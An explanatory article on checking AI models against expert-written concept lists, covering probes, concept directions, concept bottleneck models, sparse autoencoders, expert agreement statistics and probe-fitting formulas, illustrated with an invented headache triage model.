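# Expert Concept Lists as Reference Targets for Probing How AI Models Reason

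## What does it mean to check a model against an expert's list of concepts?

A concept inventory is a written list of the concepts that experts in a field think a sound judgement should rest on. A chess player's list would include king safety, and a dermatologist's would include an atypical pigment network in a skin lesion. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained machine learning models work internally, look for each listed concept inside a model and test whether the model's output depends on it. Ordinary evaluation scores the model's answers without examining the computation that produced them.

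Education researchers use the same phrase for a diagnostic test, usually multiple-choice, whose wrong options match common misconceptions. In *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, Lamkin, Patel and colleagues (2026) trace these tests back to the Force Concept Inventory in physics. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave a large set of physics inventories to OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored its answers. Researchers compare the expert lists discussed here, which have no questions or answer key, with what happens inside the model.

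### An invented triage model

In a hypothetical clinic, a language model reads messages from patients with headache and decides whether each patient should go to an emergency department now or book a routine appointment. The clinic's physicians have written down four concepts that should push the decision towards urgency: sudden onset, neck stiffness, fever, and a new headache after the age of 50. *Red and orange flags for secondary headaches in clinical practice* lists three of these among its fifteen warning signs, known as SNNOOP10. *Headache Attributed to Infection* describes the fourth, neck stiffness, as one of the most predictive signs of a central nervous system infection.

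A patient writes that her headache came on within seconds and that she cannot bring her chin to her chest. The model sends her to the emergency department, and the physicians agree. The model may have picked up the sudden onset and neck stiffness. It may instead have relied on the length of her message, if longer messages in the clinic's old records came from sicker patients, or on the fact that she wrote at three in the morning. Or it may send nearly everyone to the emergency department. The answer alone cannot separate these explanations, and a model that relies on length or time of day could misjudge a patient with the same symptoms who writes two short lines at noon.

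A program can make correct predictions without a model of its subject. In an extreme case from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models used shallow cues to outscore physicians on fictional medical questions, which real knowledge could not have helped answer. Asking a model for its reasons is not enough to show how it reached an answer either. According to work reviewed in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning that models write out systematically omits features that drive their answers.

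### What researchers look at inside the model

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer produces an output. The numbers in between are its activations. A language model computes a set of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model, computes 3,584 numbers per token at each of its 28 layers. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this model on triage cases in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). None of these numbers is labeled with a concept such as "fever", and Feldhus and Kopf explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

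A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's activations, without changing the model. For fever, they would collect a few hundred messages, label which patients have a fever, run the messages through the triage model and train the probe on the activations. If the probe then classifies new messages correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with fever. The probe has to be simple, because a complex one could compute the concept itself, which would reveal little about the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that even a simple probe can succeed by memorising words. A probe that had only memorised the word "fever" would miss a patient who writes that she is burning up.

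The activations at a given layer define a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which the point shifts when a concept is present. For example, messages about a stiff neck tend to lie further along the direction for that concept than other messages do. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) distinguishes two uses for such a vector. Researchers can monitor the concept by measuring how far along the direction a new message lies, or they can steer the model by adding the vector to the activations and then see whether the triage answer changes.

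Developers train a concept bottleneck model to predict a list of named concepts first and then make its final prediction from them. A headache version would produce four scores, one for each item on the physicians' list, and compute urgency from those four alone, so a doctor could read the scores and overwrite a wrong one. Real versions can have far more concepts. Steerling-8B, a bottleneck language model that Basu and colleagues also tested, has 33,732 medical ones. This design doesn't guarantee that the final prediction depends only on the listed concepts, because a score labelled "fever" can carry information beyond whether fever is present, a problem called concept leakage.

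A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionaries that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used had 16,384 or 65,536 entries. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them. In the triage model, they might find a feature that responds to headaches that get worse on the stairs, even if they weren't looking for one. Feldhus and Kopf point out that methods tied to a fixed set of concepts can miss such features.

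### Encoded, used, and rightly used

Checking the triage model against the list means asking, for each concept, whether the activations encode it, whether it affects the output, and whether it should. These questions are separate, so a yes to one doesn't answer the next.

Suppose researchers train a probe that detects neck stiffness in nearly every message that describes it, but removing the corresponding direction from the activations doesn't change the model's triage answers. The model first learned to predict text, and keeping track of symptoms helps with that whether or not it later affects triage. The layers that produce the answer may draw on other parts of the activations, a possibility that Li and colleagues describe for networks in general.

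Basu and colleagues found something close to this when they ran 400 triage cases through Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but this subtracts a detection rate from a measure of ranking, and the two are not directly comparable. The probe's score is also less impressive than it looks, because 132 of the hazards were among 200 vignettes written by a physician and only 12 were among 200 real patient messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 0.83.

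The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is smaller, with 60 vignettes, but it kept the clinical text fixed and varied only the form of the answer. While the models processed the patient's story, a probe could detect from their activations whether the case was an emergency, with scores of 0.95 or higher. When a model had to pick a letter from a multiple-choice list, urgency was harder to detect and the medical features under study were inactive. The researchers tracked only three such features per layer and leave open whether other clinical information reaches the answer in some other way.

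An artificial task makes it easier to separate what can be read from a model's activations from what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small language models to close nested brackets in the right order. The depth of nesting could be read from the activations, but deleting the directions that encoded it hardly changed accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's link to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points. Further tests indicated that the deleted directions had helped to set up that link at an earlier step, so calling them "unused" needs qualification.

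Li and colleagues describe a network that did use a concept researchers found in it. The network was trained on Amazon reviews, and a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. When researchers fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote positive continuations, and at another value it wrote negative ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues speak of a "clinical concept center" in a medical model only if researchers can read the concept and changing it changes what the model does.

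That still leaves the question of whether a concept ought to matter. Suppose most emergencies in the clinic's old records came in through a telephone nurse who abbreviated "patient" to "pt", and the model learned to treat "pt" as a mark of urgency. The model encodes the abbreviation, and deleting it changes the answers, but no physician would defend it as a reason. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the existing data but fails when circumstances change, such as when the nurse retires. A model can also misuse a concept that is on the expert's list. Many people with a headache and a fever have nothing worse than flu, so a model could learn from them that fever is reassuring. It would then encode fever and use it in its answers, but fever would make it rate a case as less urgent when it should do the opposite.

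*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, divides the factual side into four questions: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages can readily process, and whether later stages use it. The review's example of relevant information in an awkward format is the output of the retina, which contains the identity of the objects in view but not in a form that a linear readout can extract. A linear probe's failure on neck stiffness is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the symptom. No measurement of activations can decide whether neck stiffness should count, because that is a question about headaches rather than about the model.

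Setting the physicians' list beside what the model relies on gives four possible findings.

| Finding | In the headache example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and used | Neck stiffness makes the model more likely to choose the emergency department | Check that the effect has the right direction and a sensible size |
| Listed but unused | Removing neck stiffness changes no answers, whether or not a probe can read it | Find out what the model relies on instead |
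| Unlisted and sound | Pain that worsens with exertion raises urgency | Ask the physicians whether the list needs a fifth item |
| Unlisted and a shortcut | The abbreviation "pt" raises urgency | Correct the training data or the model |

### The list as a standard of comparison

The physicians wrote their list without looking at the model, so it contains no information about how the model works. It records what they would accept as good grounds for a decision, and only experiments on the model can show which grounds the model uses. Even if all four concepts affect the triage answer, they could account for only a small part of it, and the length of the message could account for the rest.

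The list of headache warning signs is also not settled. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system to spot these signs. They began by extracting 141 features from ten clinical guidelines, and kept seven red flags. Neck stiffness is included as a sign of meningeal irritation, but fever has no entry of its own, and age appears only in the entry for the "worst headache" of a patient's life at 40 or older. Other sources put the age threshold at 50 or 65, according to *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*, which also warns that the accuracy of the red flags remains unclear for lack of prospective studies.

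One recent prospective study matches the invented list poorly. In *Clinical Predictors of Intracranial Pathology in Emergency Department Patients with Non-traumatic Headache*, Serinken, Eken and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,522 adults in Türkiye who had a headache but no neurological deficits, and 57 of them had a cause inside the skull. Being over 50 tripled the odds of such a cause. Pain that worsened with physical activity, which the clinic's physicians left off their list, multiplied the odds by about six, but only seven of the 57 reported it, so the estimate is imprecise. Sudden onset was less common among patients with a cause inside the skull (28%) than among those without one (51%).

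This does not show that physicians should drop sudden onset. Doctors had already chosen every patient in the study for a CT scan, many probably because their headache began abruptly, which would make the sign less predictive within the group. The study also excluded anyone with a fever, so it provides no evidence about that item. But a triage model trained on records like these could well learn to give sudden onset little weight, and comparing the model with the physicians' list would then give the result "listed but unused". Whether to correct the model, the list or the choice of training records would depend on how predictive sudden onset is among headache patients who have not yet been selected for a scan.

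## Who should write the list?

The physicians in the headache clinic wrote their list from experience. They could instead have copied it from a guideline, chosen terms from a medical coding system or asked a language model. With any of these lists, someone would still have to go through hundreds of messages and mark which concepts each one contains. This labelling can take far more work than writing the list. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI for reading tissue slides, describes a trade-off in which people have to curate concept labels and clinicians get explanations they can audit in return.

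| Source of the list | Main cost | What it tends to miss | Whose view it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Minutes or hours to name the concepts | Habits the expert has never put into words | That person's |
| A panel | Months, if members must agree on definitions | Points the members could not settle | The members', after negotiation |
| A profession's own vocabulary | Little, because the profession maintains it | Cues that have no standard term | The maintaining committee's |
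| Textbooks and research papers | Reading time | Recent findings and unwritten practice | The authors' |
| A language model | A few queries | Important features it happens not to mention | A mixture of its training texts |

### Lists in practice

A single expert can write the list quickly. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model that sorts chest X-rays into healthy, lung cancer and four other conditions. A consultant radiologist highlighted the telling phrases in a sample of old reports and grouped them into 17 concepts, such as "mass" and "consolidation". Providing the list took about 20 minutes. Software then searched the reports for those phrases, skipping negated ones, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

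On 3,590 test images, XpertXAI's two highest-scoring concepts matched the reports with an F1 score of 0.842, compared with 0.799 for a model that learned its concepts without an expert. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of true items that get flagged.) XpertXAI also scored higher on diagnosis, with 0.866 against 0.792 for that model and 0.740 for an ordinary image classifier. A radiologist rated explanations for 60 X-rays and found XpertXAI's fully relevant for all 20 healthy scans and most of the 40 cancerous ones.

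The concept comparison favours XpertXAI, because Rafferty and colleagues scored every system against the radiologist's phrases and only XpertXAI was trained on them. The diagnostic figures are also inconsistent. The ordinary classifier's F1 should lie between its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731) but is higher than both, probably because the researchers averaged the numbers in different ways. The size of XpertXAI's lead is therefore uncertain.

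Agreeing on definitions takes much longer than naming concepts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed two education researchers who spent six months defining 29 things that mathematics tutors do. Each estimated spending about 300 hours on this, including labelling thousands of tutors' remarks and arguing over the difficult ones.

Professions have often written such lists already. The ICD is the international catalogue of diagnosis codes, and BI-RADS is the standard set of terms for breast imaging. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used ICD codes to check a machine-made list. A language model named the features that a sparse autoencoder had found, then had to choose a matching code from retrieved ICD-10 entries, which stopped it from inventing codes.

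The ICD mainly records what a patient had and has little room for the cues that led a doctor to the diagnosis. BI-RADS does describe cues, such as the shape and margin of a mass. But Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* that a radiologist may worry about an image even when every individual feature looks benign. A standard vocabulary can also preserve old omissions, as when a long-established scale for grading knee X-rays missed causes of pain.

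Books can supply the links between concepts as well as their names. Harmanani and colleagues had ChatGPT condense a field guide to birds and paraphrase the BI-RADS atlas, then used the text to write richer training descriptions of each image. In a version of their model with a concept bottleneck, these descriptions raised accuracy on bird species from 67.0% to 72.9%, but the score on breast ultrasound rose only from 91.8 to 92.0.

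Language models can produce lists with the least human effort. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) used ChatGPT "as a replacement for the domain experts". Four human-written examples and one query per class were enough to obtain 208 to 476 concepts for each of four text-classification datasets. Models built on these concepts classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that the lists are good, because a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts may pass on enough information for the right answer even if many of the concepts mean little.

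### What experts say, do and endorse

A physician may say that she looks for sudden onset and neck stiffness. She may also react, without noticing, to how frightened the patient sounds. She may believe that a model should ignore the patient's insurance status, even if it predicts illness. A list can record the cues she says she uses, the cues she actually uses, or the cues she thinks a model should use. A model that matches her stated reasons may still differ from her practice.

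The project by He and colleagues gives a rough measure of the gap between experts' stated rules and their practice. Six language models applied the experts' finished definitions to 4,032 remarks by tutors, and their combined labels matched the experts' own 57.8% of the time. Each expert then spent just under three hours labelling 60 difficult cases and explaining each choice. When a language model used those explanations to revise the earliest version of the definitions, agreement rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. When the experts were asked to edit proposed definitions directly, agreement stayed near the starting level. The experts evidently used rules in labelling cases that were missing from their definitions. Some of the gap may instead arise because they had written the definitions for human readers and had six months of practice by the time they explained the difficult cases.

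Watching experts at work can uncover the same kind of knowledge. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video. When clinicians disagreed about one infant, they replayed the recording until they agreed, and the developers saw them use tacit knowledge to reach a decision. One clinician wanted to compare the model's prediction with her own judgement, whereas the developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of the model's inner workings.

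Researchers can also turn an expert's stated priorities into a requirement on the model. Pang, Ke and colleagues, in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the MICCAI conference in 2024, asked a pathologist to look at 50 images of white blood cells and rank 11 concepts as high, middle or low in importance for each of five cell types. Granule colour, for instance, matters greatly for recognising an eosinophil, while cell shape hardly matters. During training they removed one concept at a time from the input to the final classifier and measured the change in the predicted probability of each cell type:

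change = |probability with all concepts − probability without this concept|

An extra term in the training objective rewarded a large change for high-ranked concepts and a small one for low-ranked concepts.

On images like those in the training set, the pathologist's ranking made almost no difference, since scores were already above 99%. On two datasets with different stains and microscopes, it raised the F1 score in all six model designs by 1.2 to 8.1 percentage points, although many of the confidence intervals overlap. Pang and colleagues also tried a random ranking in one of these designs. On one dataset, the pathologist's ranking raised the score from 66.3 to 70.5, and the random one raised it only to 67.4. On the other, the pathologist's ranking raised it from 54.5 to 58.4, while the random one lowered it to 52.7. This suggests that the gain came from the content of her ranking and not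 merely from disturbing the training, but it does not show that she follows the ranking herself.

### How far experts agree

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists examine 200 magnified images of skin lesions. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. It was 0.42 for an atypical pigment network, which dermatologists' lists often include, and 0.35 for a blue-white veil.

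Experts still disagree when they use a standard vocabulary. For BI-RADS terms in breast ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports a kappa of 0.66 for a mass's orientation but 0.33 for its margin. Experience helps somewhat. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, a study of another skin-imaging method, experienced readers agreed more than novices on all ten markers, though overall kappa was as low as 0.06.

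Kappa can mislead when nearly every case has the feature, because chance agreement is then high. Pathologists in *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* looked for unusually dark cell nuclei in mouth tissue. They agreed completely on 91% of samples, yet kappa was only 0.33. An earlier study of the same feature had almost the same kappa, 0.32, but complete agreement on only 49% of samples. Radiologists' BI-RADS categories in *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)* had a kappa of 0.21 but scored 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic. Anyone who cites an agreement figure should give the raw percentage too.

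Such disagreement limits what a probe's score can mean. If two dermatologists often disagree about whether a lesion has a blue-white veil, a probe trained on one's labels will look inaccurate when scored against the other's, regardless of what the model encodes. Labels from several experts on the same images would show how much of a probe's error falls within the range of human disagreement.

Those figures concern whether a concept is present. Experts can also disagree about what should count, and averaging their votes may hide that dispute. The mental-health experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) judged AI responses differently because they held different clinical philosophies. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of explanations for the quality of their concept-level reasoning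 and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.04). Much of the disagreement arose because some clinicians called ties more readily than others. When two raters both chose a side, they agreed in 153 of 226 comparisons (68%).

### Human labels against machine labels

If experts are scarce and inconsistent, a machine might do the labelling instead. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, using foundation models (large models trained on broad data) that relate images to text. They gave every system the same concept list, so the experiment compares labellers and does not test who should write the list. What they call expert annotations are the labels that came with three public datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated objects labelled with 42 concepts, and the task is to spot a red pill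 shape. CelebA has celebrity faces, and the task is to predict gender from 39 concepts such as hair colour. CUB covers 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as bill shape.

First they compared the machines' labels with the datasets' own. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
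| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

They then trained concept bottleneck models on each set of labels, using two CLIP-based designs, LaBo and LF-CBM. The next table gives the F1 score on the final task and four measures of concept quality. Concept AUC measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from images without it. Leakage measures how much better the learned concepts predict the answer than the true concept values do. Disentanglement is 1 when each learned concept tracks a single true concept. Impurity rises when learned concepts are related to one another in ways that the true concepts are not. Lower values are better for leakage and impurity, and higher values are better for the rest.

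| Dataset | Source of labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
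| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
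| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On CelebA, every machine-labelled model did at least as well on the task as the dataset-labelled one, but its concepts were much worse. Someone who checked only the final answers would have preferred the machine-labelled models. Where the machine labels were good, as with Grounding DINO on birds, most of the gap in concept quality disappeared. Human labels did not prevent leakage, which on CUB was highest in the model that used them.

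Several concept AUCs fall well below 0.5, the usual chance level, so it is safer to compare them with one another than to treat them as measures of absolute accuracy. The results on Shapes3d may be poor because its images look so unlike photographs. Debole and colleagues also thought larger models might label better, and current models are far stronger than the ones they tested.

Machine labels can also fail on one concept and do well on others, which an average over the whole list would hide. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared a language model's labels for three conditions with experts' labels. F1 was 0.71 for pneumonia and 0.67 for cardiac failure. For pancreatitis, which about 3% of patients had, the model found 96% of the true cases, but only 24% of the cases it flagged were real.

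### Letting the data choose

A language model can also propose concepts and leave the choice to the data. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, start with a short list, often about five yes-or-no questions, and repeatedly try to replace one of them. The method splits the data at random, typically in half. The language model sees a summary of the first part and suggests a new question, then answers it for every example. The second part decides whether the question stays:

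probability of acceptance = min(1, likelihood with the new list / likelihood with the old list)

Here the likelihood is the probability that a simple statistical model, informed by the first part, assigns to the outcomes in the second. The search always accepts a replacement that makes those outcomes more probable, and it accepts one that makes them a quarter as probable 25% of the time. Accepting some worse replacements keeps the search from settling too early. In practice, the language model suggests several candidates at once. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the search converges on the most predictive lists even if the suggestions are poor.

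On 37 small bird-identification tasks, the method averaged 68.0% accuracy, even though the language model wasn't told that the labels were species. A model that used 312 human-annotated features averaged 65.8%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. For hospital readmission after heart failure, adding four concepts from doctors' notes raised the AUC of an existing model from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of these concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the alternatives.

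The proof guarantees only prediction, so a shortcut that works in both parts of the data will pass. The same research group encountered this problem in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), where clinicians reviewed an AI agent's list after every round of a similar search. One project predicted brain injury in children, to help doctors decide who needs a CT scan. The first list reached an AUC of 0.92, partly by including a question about whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflects how doctors write. It also included bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually learn about from the scan itself. The team excluded patients who had already been scanned and required every question to be about the patient. After further changes, the final list reached 0.91.

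In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the clinicians noticed that the list left out the type of operation. The final list scored 0.73, against 0.70 for a list that an AI tool had produced in one attempt as a substitute for an expert's brainstorming. The gap was wider on later patients, at 0.76 to 0.67. Each round took the team one to two hours, and three or four rounds were enough.

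### Too fine or too coarse

An early version of XpertXAI shows how much the breadth of the concepts matters. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) began with 28 phrases from a radiologist, and the model's top-scoring concept was correct only 27.3% of the time. After the radiologist merged the phrases into six groups, it was correct 97.1% of the time, and F1 for detecting cancer rose from 0.76 to 0.94. Some of the gain in concept accuracy came from having fewer options and from no longer treating "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities" as different concepts. A failed probe for a very specific concept may likewise mean only that there were too few examples or that the labels drew distinctions that were too fine.

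Merging can also produce a concept that only restates the diagnosis. One of the six groups was "unremarkable", which means a healthy scan, and the model's task was to decide whether the scan was healthy. In XpertXAI, the only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means, so a doctor learns nothing from the explanation beyond the diagnosis.

Another problem is that two people may apply a vague concept differently. The kidney-injury team replaced broad terms with questions that included examples or thresholds, such as a heart rate above 100. The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on the original patients but fell from 0.77 to 0.76 on later ones, so the benefit was mainly in consistency. More precise wording also helps only up to a point, and the Bayesian method kept several wordings of a question about smoking because the data gave no basis for choosing between them.

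### Who has authority over the list?

Experts are strong candidates to write the list because they can tell a reason from a coincidence. It took a clinical team to see that the coma-scale question was about note-writing. But experts trained in the same tradition can share an error, and a model that had learned something true would then fail the test for disagreeing with them.

A profession's vocabulary is public, and many people have worked on it. It also lets different laboratories test for the same concepts, much as the evaluation terms in chess engines do for chess. But it was written for another purpose, so a code that works well for hospital records may poorly describe why a doctor ordered a scan.

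Language models can suggest a wide range of concepts at almost no cost, including some a team had not considered. In the readmission project, they suggested checking whether follow-up appointments had been scheduled, which a hospital can act on. But a machine-written list is a seriously flawed standard for judging another language model, because the two models may have learned from much the same texts. A misconception in those texts could appear in both and be mistaken for independent agreement.

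The people affected have a different kind of claim. One of the readmission concepts was a history of drug use. Clinicians can say whether it predicts readmission, but a patient may reasonably object to a hospital using it, especially if the score influences how staff treat her. But patients usually cannot judge whether a sign is medically informative, and removing a predictive concept could harm others whom the model would then miss. The people affected also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted how people disagreed.

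These claims conflict less if the list records each judgement separately. For example, clinicians and data can settle whether drug history predicts readmission, while patients should have a say in whether the hospital may act on it. A concept can then stay on the list as something to probe for, with a note that the model should not use it.

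## How does a listed concept become a probe or a direction?

An entry such as "sudden onset" is clear enough to the physicians who wrote it, but researchers need a rule for which messages count as examples before they can look for it inside the triage model. They also have to choose which of the model's activations to record. These choices affect a probe's reliability at least as much as the formula used to fit it.

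### From a list entry to a tested probe

The first step is to write an operational definition that a stranger could apply. For the headache clinic, "sudden onset" might mean that the patient reports that the present headache reached its worst within a minute. This includes "it hit me like a hammer", which doesn't contain the word "sudden". It excludes last year's headache, a husband's headache, and a patient who suddenly remembered to write. The labellers also need a rule for messages that never mention timing. If they label those messages "absent", along with messages about headaches that came on slowly, the probe may learn to detect whether the patient mentioned timing at all.

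Exclusion rules are useful only if the test contains cases they exclude. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated such cases automatically for *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and changing concepts in language models. They took a word related to each concept, looked for another meaning of it, and had a language model write text using that other meaning.

Their training sets had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding directions in image models and measured how many examples each needed. On photographs of faces, directions computed from averages settled at about 300 images per class, while fitted classifiers were still improving at 500.

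Researchers set some labelled messages aside for testing before they fit anything. Messages from the same patient and copies of the same text belong on the same side of this split. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed duplicate texts, including test texts that also appeared in the training data.

The next choice is which token's activations to probe. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "neck" are therefore identical in "my neck is stiff" and "my neck is fine", so no probe at that position could distinguish the two patients. Many researchers use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole message. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this in most of its experiments.

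A detail from the start of a long message may be faint at the last token. Averaging over all tokens can preserve it, but dilutes a symptom that takes up four words out of three hundred. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but lets a single token decide. In the experiments for *AbsTopK* (2025), averaging sparse-autoencoder features worked slightly better than taking the maximum. AxBench's description of its own scoring gives the maximum in one place and the average in another, so anyone repeating the benchmark should check the code. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried learning the weight of each token:

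score = sum over tokens t of a(t) × (h(t) · v), where a(t) = exp(h(t) · q) / sum over tokens s of exp(h(s) · q)

Here h(t) is the activation vector at token t, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Training fits q, which sets how much each token counts, and v, the concept direction.

The choice of layer matters because a concept's direction changes as the input passes through the network. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. The directions at the first and last of the layers in which a concept took shape had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the direction had stayed the same, estimation noise would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.970. A direction fitted at one layer may therefore not work at another.

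Henry also found that, in 341 of 493 comparisons, probes taken after this stretch did better than probes from the layer where the two classes were furthest apart. They did better than probes from other layers at a similar depth in only 263 of 493, about what chance would produce, so the advantage came from depth in general. But later layers are not always better. In the larger of the two models in AxBench, the score for difference-of-means directions fell from 0.955 at layer 20 to 0.921 at layer 31.

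Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and choose the layer using a validation set. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) did this in *MedProb* to predict answers to questions about medical images, keeping the validation cases separate from the test cases. Choosing the layer by its test score would overstate the probe's performance, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

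The recorded activations form a table with one row per message and thousands of columns. With only 300 messages, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during fitting and judge the probe only on held-out messages.

### The formulas, with an example worked by hand

Write h for the activation vector of a message, and y for its label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

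p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of the following expression over the training examples, plus the penalty on large weights:

−y log p(h) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))

The expression is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches 0. The vector w is the probe's direction.

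A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting:

v = average h with the concept − average h without it

A new activation counts as "present" if it lies further along v than the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose the triage model had only two activations per message. Two messages with sudden onset give (3,1) and (5,3), and two without it give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (4,2) and (1,2), so the direction is (4,2) − (1,2) = (3,0). This direction points along the first axis, and the midpoint between the averages on that axis is 2.5. A new message with activations (3,4) counts as "present" because its first number, 3, is above the midpoint. Its second number is higher than any in the training examples, but this doesn't affect the result because the direction's second component is 0.

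A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For these four points, it finds the same direction but puts the boundary at 2, so the two methods would classify a message at 2.2 differently.

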